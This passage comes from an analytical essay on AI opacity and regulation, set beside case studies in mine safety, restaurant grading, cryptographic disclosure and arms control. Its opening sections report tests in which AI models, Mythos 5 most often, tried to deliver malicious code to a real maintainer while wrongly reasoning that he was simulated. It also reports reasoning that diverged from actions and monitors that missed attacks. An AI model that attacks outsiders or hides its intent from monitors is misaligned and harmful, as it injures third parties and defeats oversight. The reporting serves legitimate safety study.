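Correcting the mistake was therefore not enough to stop the attack, but this does not settle what caused it. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of simulation, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, although it really was 2026. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack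 of ability does not explain them. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured whatever conclusions let a model finish its task. They describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect, because they lacked information about the training.

At least two explanations fit their results. The statements about simulation might accompany the attack without causing it. Or, despite the corrections, the model might reach the false conclusion again as it works and attack because of it. The longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, which fits the second explanation. In principle, researchers could test this by finding the features that represent "this is a simulation", suppressing them, and seeing whether the attacks stop.

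The replays also began after the attack had started. XenoSpectrum reports that models attacked less often when they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. The replays may therefore reveal more about why a model persists with a plan than about why it adopts one.

#### Comparing models

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning text.

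| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
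| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but the reasoning text suggests that GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. A tester who saw only the models' actions would have missed this difference. However, reasoning text is itself model output and can be a poor guide to what the model does. In a separate sabotage test, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning and actions disagreed in 65% of the cases where it continued the sabotage, compared with 5–8% for two earlier models, but AISI did not know why.

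The investigators also could not agree on why Anthropic's newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. Even if they did not recognise it, Opus 5.5 made no attempt in only 300 runs, so by the 3/*n* rule its true rate in such scenarios could be as high as 1%. That upper limit is itself uncertain because the 300 runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times.

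#### Preventing a repeat

By 23 October, less than three months after the incident, both organisations had published detailed analyses. They could reproduce the behaviour and rule out the simplest explanation, but could not identify its cause. By contrast, when AECL found the fault in the Therac-25's counter, its engineers could explain why the machine had skipped its safety check and correct the program.

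AISI did not need a full explanation to prevent a repeat. It stopped leaving internet access on during these exercises. Like the circuit that cuts off an excessive X-ray beam, this works regardless of what happens inside the model. It is less useful for a product that needs internet access to work.

Harm can also go unnoticed when it is recorded. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models broke into real systems during exercises. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered that case only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss an attack that the reasoning presents as harmless.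 According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic thinks its monitor would probably have missed one of these cases for that reason.

### Understanding can make AI more capable

Developers also have commercial reasons to understand their models. Amodei writes that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes work in finance and other fields, where a few mistakes could do great harm, and that the law blocks its use in some mortgage decisions because lenders have to explain them. He planned to use interpretability to give Anthropic a competitive advantage in such markets. He also hopes a scan would reveal a model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses", and a developer who knows the weaknesses can try to train them away.

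Better understanding could therefore increase the total harm from AI even if it made each use safer. If inspection halved the expected harm per use but led people to use AI three times as often in dangerous settings, total harm would rise by half. Amodei would answer that capabilities are advancing quickly anyway, so interpretability mostly helps safety catch up. This argument is plausible for research that finds faults, but weaker for research that mainly improves the product.

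## Whether public disclosure reduces harm

What developers find inside a model protects other people only if someone acts on it. Volkswagen and the Post Office knew about serious problems for years and hid them, so governments often require disclosure, which means giving information about a system or its record to regulators, users or the public. A law can require different kinds of disclosure, as these examples show:

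| | To a regulator | To everyone |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | Carmakers describe devices that weaken emissions controls | NIST publishes the full method behind a cryptographic standard |
| What has gone wrong | Hospitals report injuries from medical devices | Waymo publishes figures on its crashes |

For most subpostmasters, Horizon's error records would have been more useful than its source code.

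Disclosure reduces harm only if someone receives the information, understands it, can act on it, and by acting makes the discloser behave more safely. The Tyler hospital was never told about the earlier Therac-25 injuries. A borrower may receive a page of regression coefficients and not understand it. The FAA expected more 737 MAX crashes unless Boeing fixed the plane, but let it keep flying. If each of the four conditions is met 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four are met only 41% of the time.

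### Mine-safety records

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. That section requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to list their serious safety violations, penalties and deaths in those reports. They must also announce any "imminent danger order", an especially serious finding by an inspector, within four business days.

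The government's mine inspectorate had been posting the same records online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. The new rule therefore changed who saw the information without adding to it. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used this to measure what wider circulation does. They compared mines belonging to the 151 companies that the rule covered with mines belonging to other owners:

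effect = (change in covered mines) − (change in other mines)

Subtracting the change at the other mines removes the effect of anything that affected all mines equally, such as a recession. Violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% in the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by about 13%. Miners in the covered coal mines also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

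The disaster itself might explain the improvement. According to *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, accident rates at other mines in the same state fall by 18–80% in the second year after a disaster. If public anger in 2010 fell mostly on large companies with shareholders, their mines might have become safer without any new rule. But Christensen and colleagues found that safety at these companies' mines and at other mines had followed similar trends from 2000 until the rule. Both groups had also responded similarly to a 2006 law that Congress passed for all mines after two accidents killed 14 miners. These findings make the explanation less likely, though public anger in 2010 could still have affected the two groups differently.

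The pressure seems to have come from investors. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after such an announcement as when the order appeared only on the inspectorate's website. Few people visited that website, which ranked 54,506th in the United States in 2015. Ten years after the inspectorate began publishing safety records, even the senator who introduced the rule said that nothing required their public disclosure.

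The financial reports added up the violations at all of a company's mines, which had been hard for an outsider to do. Investors could compare the total with a competitor's without knowing how a mine works.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The most famous evidence for disclosure comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display a card with the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection, and inspectors began issuing the cards in January 1998.

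Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), reported that disclosure raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. A restaurant earned about 5% more with an A than with a B, although scores had previously made no difference to revenue. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California. The hospital figures mattered most, because more lenient inspections could also have raised the scores.

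Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited Los Angeles's fall in illness in 61% of the debates the paper identified. The researchers had believed the result themselves and planned a randomised trial of grades around Seattle, but they calculated that hospital admissions varied too much from year to year for the trial to detect even a 20% fall reliably. To find out why the result in Los Angeles had been so clear, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26.

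The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state just before the grades arrived. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch were apparently the main cause. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella cases fell just as far:

| Year | Cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Cases per 100,000, Orange County |
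|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they instead compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and allowed food-borne and other digestive illnesses to follow separate trends, the effect disappeared.

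Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of southern California. One possible explanation is that the grades also made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner, but salmonella in Orange County had been falling since 1995, before any grades existed. In response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* added two earlier years to Jin and Leslie's new analysis and found no evidence that grades affected hospital admissions.

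Grades could have prevented a good deal of illness, and the reanalysis does not rule this out. In one of Ho and colleagues' comparisons with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of compulsory grades on illness was zero, but the 95% range ran from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%.

Ho and colleagues did not retest the effects on scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, it is again unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than generous grading. *Fudging the nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections, describes grade inflation in San Diego and erratic grading in New York.

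There is better evidence that people respond to information they see while making a choice. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on Yelp, a website people use to choose restaurants. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, and a prominent warning cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive a second one.

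Disclosure can also change behaviour for the worse. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study which concluded that public report cards on heart surgery had left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A surgeon can improve a published death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest people. Leslie similarly worries that health insurers, if graded, might adapt to whatever the grade measures, even if it is not what patients need (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

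### From frequent harms to rare catastrophes

Mining injuries are common enough to count, but mining disasters are not. If a researcher compares two equally long periods, chance alone makes the difference between the two counts vary by roughly the square root of their sum. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 13% fall at the usual standard of evidence, the number of events expected in the first period has to be about

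(2.8 / 0.13)² × 1.87 ≈ 870

Christensen and colleagues cite a count of five mining disasters in the United States from 2000 to 2014. At that rate, each of the two periods being compared would have to last about 2,600 years. Food poisoning presents a milder version of this problem because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. Ho and colleagues warn in an earlier version of their paper that research designs with proper safeguards against false alarms cannot detect even substantial effects.

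Any claim that disclosure prevents catastrophes therefore depends on an argument about causes. The argument is good where small and large accidents share a cause. A mine owner who improves the ventilation to avoid a published violation also makes an explosion less likely. But a company can reduce ordinary injuries without reducing the risk of a rare catastrophe. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. Publishing injury rates would have encouraged the same mistake.

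Pressure from investors also weakens as the possible harm grows. The shareholders of a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, whether an accident does that much damage or a hundred times more. They have good reason to care about fines and closures, but much less reason to care about damage beyond the company's value.

The Upper Big Branch mine's safety records had been online for ten years when the mine exploded. Displaying them more prominently might have helped, since they included violations as well as past disasters. But a new technology may have no such record. The 737 MAX had no crashes to list when the FAA most needed to know how MCAS worked. When a technology's first failure would be a catastrophe, disclosing how it works to a regulator who can understand it is more useful than publishing its safety record.

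### Secrecy and attackers

Publishing a list of past accidents seldom helps anyone cause another, but publishing a description of how a system works can help an attacker. Cryptographers have long studied this problem. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key.

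An army that issues the same cipher machine to thousands of soldiers should expect the enemy to capture one. If the key was the only secret, the army can change it by the next morning, but replacing every machine takes years.

The principle tells designers not to depend on secrecy, but it does not require them to publish anything. The case for publishing is that outsiders may find weaknesses the designers missed. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's hope that AI-driven attacks will give people "real confidence" in the schemes that survive. The principle is hard to apply where designers cannot confine the secret to a key. A filter that stops an AI model from giving out dangerous information has no key to change, and someone who knows exactly how it works can search for requests that get past it.

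#### Anderson's tie

Software companies have long argued that publishing a program's source code helps attackers, while supporters of open code reply that publishing helps people fix the program's flaws. In 2002 the security researcher Ross Anderson argued that, under standard assumptions, the two effects cancel out.

His starting point was that in a large program with many faults, the rate at which testing finds new ones falls in proportion to the hours already spent:

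rate of finding faults = *K* / *t*

*K* is the number of hours of testing needed for each hour of average running between failures. Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every hour of searching λ times less productive, for the testers and the attackers alike. After *t* hours, the testers have achieved only what *t*/λ hours would have achieved with open code, so λ times as many opportunities remain for an attacker. But the attackers are also λ times slower, which gives

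(1/λ) × *K* / (*t*/λ) = *K* / *t*

If *K* is 20 and the testers spend 1,000 hours, an attacker finds a hole about every 50 hours whether the code is open or closed.

Anderson thought real systems can depart from the assumptions that make open and closed code equally secure, and he wanted people to argue about those particular departures. One is that a company's own testers can read the code even when attackers cannot, so secrecy doesn't slow the testers, and the rate at which attackers find faults falls to *K*/(λ*t*). Open code can make up for this by attracting more people to find and report faults. If it brings in *n* times as many hours of friendly testing, the attackers' rate is *K*/(*nt*), so open code is safer when *n* is greater than λ. A popular program that thousands of engineers examine may meet this condition, but an obscure one that nobody reads will not.

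The formula assumes that faults never run out, which is reasonable for a program as large as an operating system. But if a program is small enough for testers to find every fault, making the search easier helps defenders permanently, because no faults are left for later attackers to find.

After finding a fault, defenders also have to repair it and install the repair. Suppose attackers need 30 days to study a published repair and turn it into an attack, while hospitals need 60 days to install it. The hospitals are exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospitals are no faster, the hospitals are exposed for 59 days.

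AI changes several of these quantities at once. If a model can analyse a finished program almost as easily as its source code, λ falls towards one and closing the code protects little. AI can also give both attackers and defenders many more hours of searching. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The companies also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The warning is evidence that bug-finding has become faster and that slow repair is the danger. It does not compare open code with closed code, so it does not show which gains more.

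### The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

Some flaws take so long to repair that publishing them immediately would help attackers for years. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

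The companies disclosed what the public could act on. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They also moved up their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. A bank can make the same switch to protect its customers without knowing how the attack works.

Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic pointed out that neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone depended on it. Publishing these attacks in full did no harm and prevented a bad standard, whereas publishing the December findings could have given attackers a method before most organisations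 could respond.

Withholding works only while nobody else makes the same discovery, and two companies had already made such discoveries separately. If a hostile government had a 10% chance each month of finding the weaknesses too (an invented figure), the chance that they remain secret would be 53% after six months and 28% after a year. The announcement may also shorten the search, because everyone now knows there is something to find in the older methods. And if the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker can record messages now and read them after learning the method, so a later repair will not protect those messages.

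*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that nobody can expect mathematical discoveries to stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them. Confidence in a cipher should come from its surviving serious attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. Her argument implies that secrecy can only delay adversaries, so the case for withholding a discovery depends on how well defenders use the delay.

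The arrangement also requires outsiders to trust, without being able to check the evidence, that the threat is not immediate and that the government will use its knowledge for defence. The NSA protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that others have not repaired. Its part in Dual_EC_DRBG gives people reason for suspicion. In this case, however, it publicly urged a faster switch to the new standards, as an agency focused on defence would.

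Accounts of the NSA's private dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic conflict. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes this. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Limited disclosure would be easier to trust if an independent group of cryptographers could examine the findings and say publicly whether the delay was justified.

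### Inspection between rivals

The problem is harder when the party asking for information might attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Each side wants to know that the other is keeping its promises, but an inspection thorough enough to prove it may also reveal where to strike.

Their argument comes down to two thresholds. Let *v* be the least an inspector has to see to be confident that a state is complying, and *s* the most that the state can reveal without becoming easier to attack. An agreement is possible only if

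*v* ≤ *s*

If *v* is greater than *s*, the two states may fail to agree even if both prefer a world with fewer weapons and neither plans to cheat.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them, and many governments concluded that it was hiding weapons. But inspectors who could enter any building could also learn how Saddam Hussein's guards protected him. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and many of their targets belonged to the security forces. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of the banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed most of what it was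 accused of hiding but had never allowed enough access to prove it.

Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in the arms races between the great powers before the Second World War and between the superpowers during the Cold War. They estimate that their three cases account for almost 40% of the resources the world devoted to arms over two centuries.

Better inspection can make an agreement possible by lowering *v*. Under the START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. They inspected submarine missiles in port, so they did not need to know where the submarines went at sea. Inspections of AI models would need similar limits, because anyone who receives a full copy of a model's weights to check them can also run the model.

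## Whether opacity should itself be a reason to regulate

Disclosure can end secrecy, and a good interpreter can close an expertise gap, but neither produces an explanation that a system's own makers lack. Some people therefore want governments to treat opacity as a reason to intervene, even before anyone has shown that a particular system does harm. Their argument has four steps:

1. Opacity makes it more likely that harm will go undetected.
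2. People exposed to an opaque system cannot judge the risk, so they cannot properly consent to it.
3. Markets do not correct faults that buyers cannot see.
4. The state should therefore treat opacity as a ground for intervention.

### Undetected harm

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives examples of faults that hidden workings helped to conceal. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter. Its proprietary model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not discover why. Rudin also describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" in the image. The word describes the X-ray machine, not the patient, so the network could fail when a hospital bought new equipment.

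Yet people noticed both faults without a full explanation of either model. Other air-quality models contradicted BreezoMeter's, and the researchers who worked on the X-ray network found its fault. Opacity makes faults harder to find, but how much harder depends on what else people can check. An opaque method can also be good. Schliesser (2026) recalls in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that physicists used some computer simulations that were inscrutable in practice.

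### Consent

A defendant who distrusts a court's risk score cannot choose another court, and the judge may not understand the score. COMPAS, which some American courts use to predict reoffending, does not take into account how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know the score omits it. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* treats opacity as a threat to the legitimacy of public decisions, because officials cannot account for what they do not understand. It adds that people may overestimate the problem, since many public systems use fairly simple models.

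However, consent does not usually require knowing how something works. A patient can sensibly agree to take a poorly understood drug such as metformin if she knows how often it helps and how often it harms. Testers can provide such figures for common harms but not for very rare catastrophes, so the argument from consent is much stronger for those catastrophes.

People also face risks from transparent technologies without having agreed to them. A family living beside a chemical plant may have had no say in its construction, even if the engineers fully understand how it works. If lack of choice justifies regulation, it justifies regulating the chemical plant too.

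### Markets

Suppose a careful company's system is worth $100,000 to a hospital and a careless company's is worth $40,000. If half the systems on sale are of each kind and the hospital cannot tell them apart, it will pay at most the average, $70,000. A careful company that spends $80,000 on each system will lose money and leave the market. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars.

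The careful company can respond by guaranteeing to pay $400,000 for each system that fails. If 1% of its systems fail, the guarantee costs it $4,000 per system on average. The same guarantee would cost a careless company with a 20% failure rate $80,000 per system, more than it could gain by imitating the careful one. The hospital can then use the guarantee to choose between them without looking inside either product.

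A guarantee works only if the buyer notices the failures and suffers from them. When nH Predict wrongly forecast how much care patients would need, the patients suffered the consequences. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to reveal, and Cofone reports that a federal court did not order it to hand over internal documents until March 2026. Rudin sees the same conflict in criminal justice, where a prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a risk score while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

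Companies often defend secrecy by arguing that people would manipulate a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone replies that this is a danger only if people can easily change the facts the system uses without improving themselves. For example, a borrower who raises her credit score by paying every bill on time for years has become a better borrower.

Market failure gives the state a reason to act, but a regulator may understand an opaque model no better than a buyer does. Unlike a buyer, the state can force a company to hand over records, and it can keep a product off the market until someone has tested it. Those powers are just as useful against dangerous products that everyone understands. The four steps therefore give reasons to regulate hidden and unchosen harm, but they do not show that opacity alone justifies regulation.

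### Whether accuracy has to suffer

Rudin has a different reason for acting against opacity, which is that it often brings no benefit. She compares COMPAS with a model that an algorithm produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences;
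- the person has more than three previous offences.

On the Florida data, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person. The extra facts also create opportunities for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

An interpretable model can even end up more accurate. Rudin's team used records going back to the 1890s to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On any fixed set of data, the methods the team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But seeing what the simpler models were doing helped the team find mistakes in the data and in its own assumptions. Correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the method did.

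Rudin is also sceptical of adding an explanation to an opaque model afterwards. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If its outputs always matched the original's, nobody would need the original. If they match 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and the user does not know which. Some explanations of image classifiers highlight the part of a picture that the network used. In one of Rudin's examples, the highlighted areas looked essentially the same whether they were meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

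Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model is at the same task. She accepts that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that applying her rule too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

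Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and previous offences. It is weaker for images, where she argues only that developers can add some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her rule therefore gives good reason to replace COMPAS, but it would permit a frontier AI model, because no interpretable model can do the same job of holding conversations and writing software.

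### Judging a system by its purpose and results

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody decided that each system was fit for a purpose and must have had reasons. Outsiders can ask what those reasons were, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they tested the result. They can also compare what goes into the system with what comes out and what happens to people afterwards. Kroll points out that aircraft makers give strong guarantees of safety even though aircraft are extremely complicated.

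Suppose a credit model has learned that well-dressed applicants tend to repay their loans. Kroll thinks a reviewer should reject the model even if the pattern is real, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. The reviewer needs to know that the model uses clothing, but not how it weighs clothing against everything else. Kroll calls the result malpractice if a company trains a model without working out what the model is supposed to capture.

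*Transparency as design publicity* applies a similar idea to fairness. It proposes justifying an opaque algorithm by its goals and measured performance, much as people might judge a tax system by its overall effects instead of by each tax bill.

This approach suits a program with one job. A developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it, so it is unclear what "fit for purpose" would mean. Measured results also come too late if the first bad result is a catastrophe. Kroll goes too far in writing that people can always explain a system's mechanisms, since investigators could not establish why Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026. But Kroll is right that people can still review human choices, such as the UK AI Security Institute's decision to leave internet access on during that test.

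### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

People are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of AI overestimate how well people can explain themselves. A loan officer may approve an applicant mainly because he likes how she looks, then sincerely give some other reason. Courts and agencies ask officials for reasons, but have never asked them to explain what happened in their brains.

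Zerilli and colleagues mainly criticize a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that meant accepting less accurate systems. Zerilli and colleagues object that no judge or doctor meets this standard, and that the rule could keep neural networks out of the fields where they would do the most good. They support a right to the kind of explanation people give one another, such as which factors mattered most.

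The double standard may arise partly because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes, think this belief makes people worry more about algorithms.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think AI should be held to a higher standard, as Ross (2022) notes in *AI and the expert*. The Boeing 737 MAX supports their view. In everyday terms, the MCAS software pushed the plane's nose down because it "believed" the nose was too high. That explanation would not have helped anyone prevent another crash, but engineers could change the design once they knew that MCAS relied on one sensor. Nobody can redesign a judge this way, so it is reasonable to demand more of the machine. The argument is weaker for a large neural network, whose developers can retrain it but usually cannot find and correct the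 one part at fault.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people and machines may be equally opaque but argues that human opacity is less dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly and differ greatly from one another, so they may fail in ways nobody has seen. For example, lawyers know what to look for in a prejudiced judge, but a program may discriminate in ways they don't expect. That discrimination may be harder to detect if the program also gives plausible reasons for its decisions.

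This is the best reply to Zerilli and colleagues, although calling humans "safe" is questionable when they have started world wars. It justifies a higher standard for unfamiliar systems more than for opaque ones. Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and people had watched it for a long time. Scale is another difference, because a biased program can affect every court that uses it, while a biased judge affects one courtroom.

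### Whether opaque AI is like an expert

Ross thinks comparing opaque AI with experts is more useful than comparing it with ordinary people. Patients rightly trust doctors whose reasoning they could not follow without years of training, because medical boards license doctors and remove bad ones, and because independent experts often reach the same conclusion. In Ross's view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so other good evidence of trustworthiness could replace it.

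She suggests asking whether a decision could seriously affect anyone's welfare and, if so, whether a transparent process could do the job equally well. If no transparent process could, opaque AI may be acceptable as long as the benefits of success outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from not doing the task at all. Counting the harm from inaction matters in fields such as storm forecasting and food production, where refusing to use a better but opaque method could lead to deaths.

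The comparison between doctors and AI fails when the opacity is inherent. Another doctor can check reasoning that is opaque to a patient, but there may be no one who can follow how a neural network reached a diagnosis. Ross also accepts that methods of certifying AI lack the long record that supports medical licensing. She tentatively suggests measuring an AI model's experience in epochs, which are complete passes through its training data, instead of years. This is a poor substitute, because repeated passes through the same data give the model no experience of treating patients.

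Ross also suggests building several independent models and seeing whether they agree. Agreement would provide some evidence, but less than if the models failed independently, because models trained on similar data may fail on the same inputs, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

### The precautionary principle

People who want to restrict poorly understood technologies often appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly that it is better to be safe than sorry. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, distinguishes weak versions from strong ones. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version allows governments to regulate an opaque system but does not require them to ban it.

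The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 went further, declaring that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Taken literally and applied beyond nature, this would forbid almost any inherently opaque system. It would also have stopped Jenner's smallpox vaccine. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists issued in 1998, would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. If the possible harm is catastrophic, the developer of an opaque system may be unable to meet that burden, because testing cannot confirm ultra-high reliability. The requirement could therefore ban even a safe system.

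Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids everything, including itself. Long tests protect patients from bad drugs but also delay good ones, and some people die waiting. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. He also discusses a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year. It might have saved over 100 lives a year, or as few as six. Spending on regulation also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, so the rule might have caused between four and nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates, but they illustrate why a regulator cannot simply choose the cautious option.

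His objection defeats a general ban on technologies people do not understand, but it is weaker when the possible harm is far larger than the benefit of going ahead at once. Suppose a year of extra testing would lower the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by one in 1,000. The delay would save 10,000 lives on average, so it would be worthwhile unless the technology would have saved more than that during the year. If the testing lowered the chance by only one in a million, the delay would save ten lives on average. The right choice therefore depends on how much the testing would lower the chance of disaster, which is hard to estimate for an opaque technology.

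When nobody can estimate the probabilities, some decision theorists recommend a different rule, called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense only under special conditions, one of which is that the chooser gives up little by playing safe. A country that gave up advanced AI might lose new medicines and much else, so maximin does not clearly apply to AI.

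Opponents of precaution often want governments to wait until they know more before regulating, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, quotes this view about regulation aimed at existential risk from AI. Waiting is sensible if knowledge will arrive anyway and early mistakes are small. But regulators may learn little about an opaque system unless they require someone to study it, and the first mistake could be catastrophic.

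### Three systems and three rules

A government could regulate systems that are opaque, systems that could do serious harm, or only systems that meet both conditions. The choice affects whether the rules cover a spam filter, a hospital triage model that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, or a frontier general-purpose AI model. The spam filter and the frontier model are both neural networks. The hospital could use either a neural network or a published table of points for symptoms.

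| System | Opacity alone | Possible harm alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Regulate | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Triage by points | Leave alone | Regulate | Leave alone |
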